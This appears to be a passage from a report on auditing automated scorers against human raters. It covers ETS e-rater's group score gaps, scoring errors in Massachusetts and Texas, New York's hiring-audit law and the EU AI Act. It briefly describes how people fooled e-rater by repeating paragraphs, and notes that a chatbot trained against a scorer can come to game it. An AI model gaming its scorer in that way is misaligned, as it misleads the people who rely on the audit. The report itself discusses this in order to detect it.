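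Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 and an average gap of 0.01, both comfortably within the limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile if they all come from the same answers, so the low PRMSE may partly reflect a small sample of double-marked answers. An auditor who sees such a conflict should still find the cause before using the scorer.

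### Essays from mainland China

ETS tested e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. Each candidate wrote one essay giving a view on an issue and another assessing an argument. Across all questions combined, e-rater met the limits on agreement and average marks, and on issue essays it agreed with a human rater more closely than a second human did.

Results varied more across individual questions. When ETS used one general model for every question, 37 of the 139 argument questions exceeded the limit for the average gap, and 17 exceeded the limit for lost agreement. ETS still preferred the general model because it was easier to maintain.

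The group results were more serious. E-rater's marks for issue essays from China were up to 0.60 standard deviations above the human marks, four times the limit for candidates overall and six times the limit for a single group. On argument essays, it marked African American candidates up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did.

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) found the same pattern. On the six-point scale, e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. The difference was much smaller for Taiwan, which shares the language, so the researchers looked for a cultural explanation. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters mark such passages down as off-topic, but e-rater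 could not recognise them.

An auditor has to compare average scores as well as correlations, because a scorer can correlate well with human raters and still score one group lower than they do. On argument essays, e-rater correlated with a human rater about as well as two human raters did with each other in every American group. But African American candidates averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

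ETS researchers repeated the comparison on issue essays from 2009 and 2010. A positive gap means that e-rater gave the higher marks.

| Candidates | Human average | E-rater average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

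Expert raters then re-marked 403 essays on which e-rater and human raters had disagreed most, including argument essays by candidates from Taiwan and by African American candidates. E-rater appeared to be too lenient on language errors, to give too much credit for length and occasionally to give too little for content. Issue essays from China were longer than average and contained more language errors, so both the leniency and the extra credit for length would have raised their marks.

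In a later account of this research, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) say that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules. E-rater instead added up weighted features, so strengths such as length could make up for a serious fault.

### Using the engine only as a check

Because of these group differences, ETS decided that e-rater's mark would not count towards a GRE score. One person marks each essay, and if e-rater's mark is within half a point of the human mark, the human mark stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and ETS normally averages the two human marks. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human mark.

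If disagreement were as common in the hospital audit, this arrangement would take a little over 70 hours of clinicians' time, compared with 100 hours for two clinicians to read all 1,000 replies. That saving is useful but far smaller than most people hope for from a scorer. The check also can't catch a mistake that the clinician and the scorer both make.

Counting e-rater's mark in the final score would have been slightly more accurate for candidates as a whole. ETS studied 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice, and used marks from one sitting to predict the all-human total from the other. The prediction was within half a point 77.7% of the time with one human mark per essay combined with e-rater's, 76.6% with two human marks, 75.5% with one human mark checked by e-rater, and 72.9% with one human mark alone. ETS gave up about two percentage points of accuracy to keep e-rater's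 group differences out of the final score, which seems a good trade for an admissions test.

ETS also tested whether people could fool an early version of e-rater. It explained how e-rater worked to 27 people, including students, linguistics professors and its own writing specialists, and asked them to write essays that would get the wrong mark. Of 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Repeating paragraphs several times worked especially well. Across all the essays, two human readers' marks had a correlation of 0.82, but e-rater's marks had a correlation of only about 0.4 with either reader's. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays to human readers.

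The health service could copy the ETS experiment by asking a few clinicians to write bad replies that they expect the scorer to pass. A vendor that trains a chatbot against the scorer can end up producing such replies without anyone planning them.

### The Massachusetts error

The most visible recent failures have been in school tests. In 2025, Massachusetts misscored about 1,400 of 750,000 state test essays, roughly 0.2%, because of what officials called a temporary technical issue with AI scoring. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 school districts.

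A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. Two essays' scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, but the teacher thought it deserved a 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated, rescored the affected essays and checked additional random batches. It had resolved the issue by early August.

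Ordinary validation would probably have missed a fault this rare. A random sample of 500 essays would contain about one of the 1,400 on average, and none 39% of the time. Even a sample that included one would show almost no change in kappa. The teacher found the fault because districts could see the marks alongside the essays before the results became final. In the hospital audit, clinicians could likewise read the replies with the most extreme marks alongside those marks, starting with well-written replies that received the lowest score.

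### Re-marking in Texas

An automated engine first marks the written answers in Texas's STAAR tests, and human scorers then mark at least 25% of them. The Texas Education Agency uses the human marks to monitor the engine. Families can request a new mark for $50 (The Texas Tribune, 2024), and the agency waives the fee if the score rises.

School districts have also requested re-marking in bulk. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that districts and families had so far submitted roughly 21,600 of the more than 3 million reading tests from the 2024–25 school year. Nearly 6,200 of those scores changed, about 29% of the requests but only 0.2% of all the tests.

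The engine's error rate probably lies between these two percentages. The 29% is likely too high for tests in general, because districts choose which tests to send back, presumably the ones they expect to improve. The 0.2% is likely too low, because nobody re-marked the other 99% of the tests.

Texas also doesn't allow a score to fall on review, so ordinary disagreement between raters can only raise scores. Suppose two raters would disagree on 40% of essays, and the second mark is as likely to be higher as lower. Re-marking would then raise 20% of the scores even if the first marks had no bias.

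Some of the figures are harder to attribute to chance. Dallas asked for more than 5,400 written answers to be rescored, and 35% came back higher, compared with about 43% the year before. For third-graders, the share that came back higher was 85% in Dallas and 70% across the state, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, a post by ATPE, a Texas teachers' association that wanted lawmakers to slow changes to the tests. The engine may have been too harsh on young children's writing, or the districts may have been good at choosing which third-grade tests to contest. Rescoring a random sample of third-grade answers, allowing scores to rise or fall, would show which explanation is right.

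Texas uses the results to grade schools, so changing even a few marks can have large consequences. The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 schools in Arlington received higher scores after human re-marking in December 2025, and some of their ratings rose from an F to a D.

In a larger correction in 2026, the state raised the scores of about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams. An official told The Texas Tribune that the engine had marked none of the answers involved. They were short typed entries, such as a number or a word, which content experts had reviewed.

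Language models now supplement the older scoring engines in school testing. The Center for Assessment (2026) says an operational scorer must be validated against human ratings and must be deterministic, meaning the same answer always gets the same mark. Many LLM judges would need changes to meet the second requirement. WestEd, an education research organisation, recommends collecting extra essays from smaller groups of students and publishing results for every group.

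### What New York's hiring audits measure

In hiring, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires an employer that uses a covered scorer for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor examine the scorer every year and to publish a summary of the results. These audits test something much narrower than the essay limits do. The auditor compares outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the scorer selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, and if it gives marks, the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Each group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate.

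Impact ratios don't show whether the scorer can identify good workers. If the health service's scorer gave helpline applicants random marks, about half of every group would score above the median, and every impact ratio would be close to 1. A scorer that accurately measured problem-solving could produce a much lower ratio if one group of applicants had more experience. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the scorer.

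*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, therefore uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit". It also notes that the audits cover only race and gender. They would not reveal that an applicant had lost marks because of age, disability or a regional accent.

Few employers seem to publish audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One reason may be that New York City's AI hiring law is narrow. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law covers a scorer only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters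 treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply.

Weak enforcement is another likely reason. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". When the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

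The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the auditor's independence or the data and methods used. Nobody had fully investigated these, but the difference suggests that the department's reviews were superficial.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The city promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations. It declined to look systematically for employers that break the law without attracting complaints, saying it lacked resources and had seen no evidence of widespread violations. That leaves a serious gap, because applicants can't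 easily complain about a scorer they don't know about.

The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discussed it alongside newer rules in Illinois. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify people about AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use.

### Validity rules and the EU AI Act

US federal guidance has come closer to requiring evidence that a selection test works. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose test had such an impact then had to show that the test was valid, for instance that its scores predicted job performance, and close agreement with recruiters would not be enough.

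The guidelines have lost much of their practical force. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unequal impact. Applicants can still sue, because the order could not repeal the civil rights statute behind those cases, but employers face less federal pressure to show that their scorers are valid.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate job candidates or triage emergency patients. It also classes many medical devices that contain AI as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for possible bias, allow for human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which they must state in the instructions for use. These duties will apply to hiring and emergency triage systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such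 as medical devices from August 2, 2028. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to these dates, The National Law Review reported that month.

Either date could apply to the health service's chatbot, depending on whether it counts as a triage system or a medical device. A scorer that ranks applicants for the helpline would itself be high-risk, but one that only grades the chatbot's replies for an audit probably would not be, because it makes no decision about a patient.

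The Act requires developers to document their testing methods and measures of accuracy, so a vendor that tested its chatbot with an LLM judge would presumably have to disclose that. But neither the Act nor Local Law 144 specifies how closely such a judge must match human raters, and no medical regulator appears to have set a standard either.
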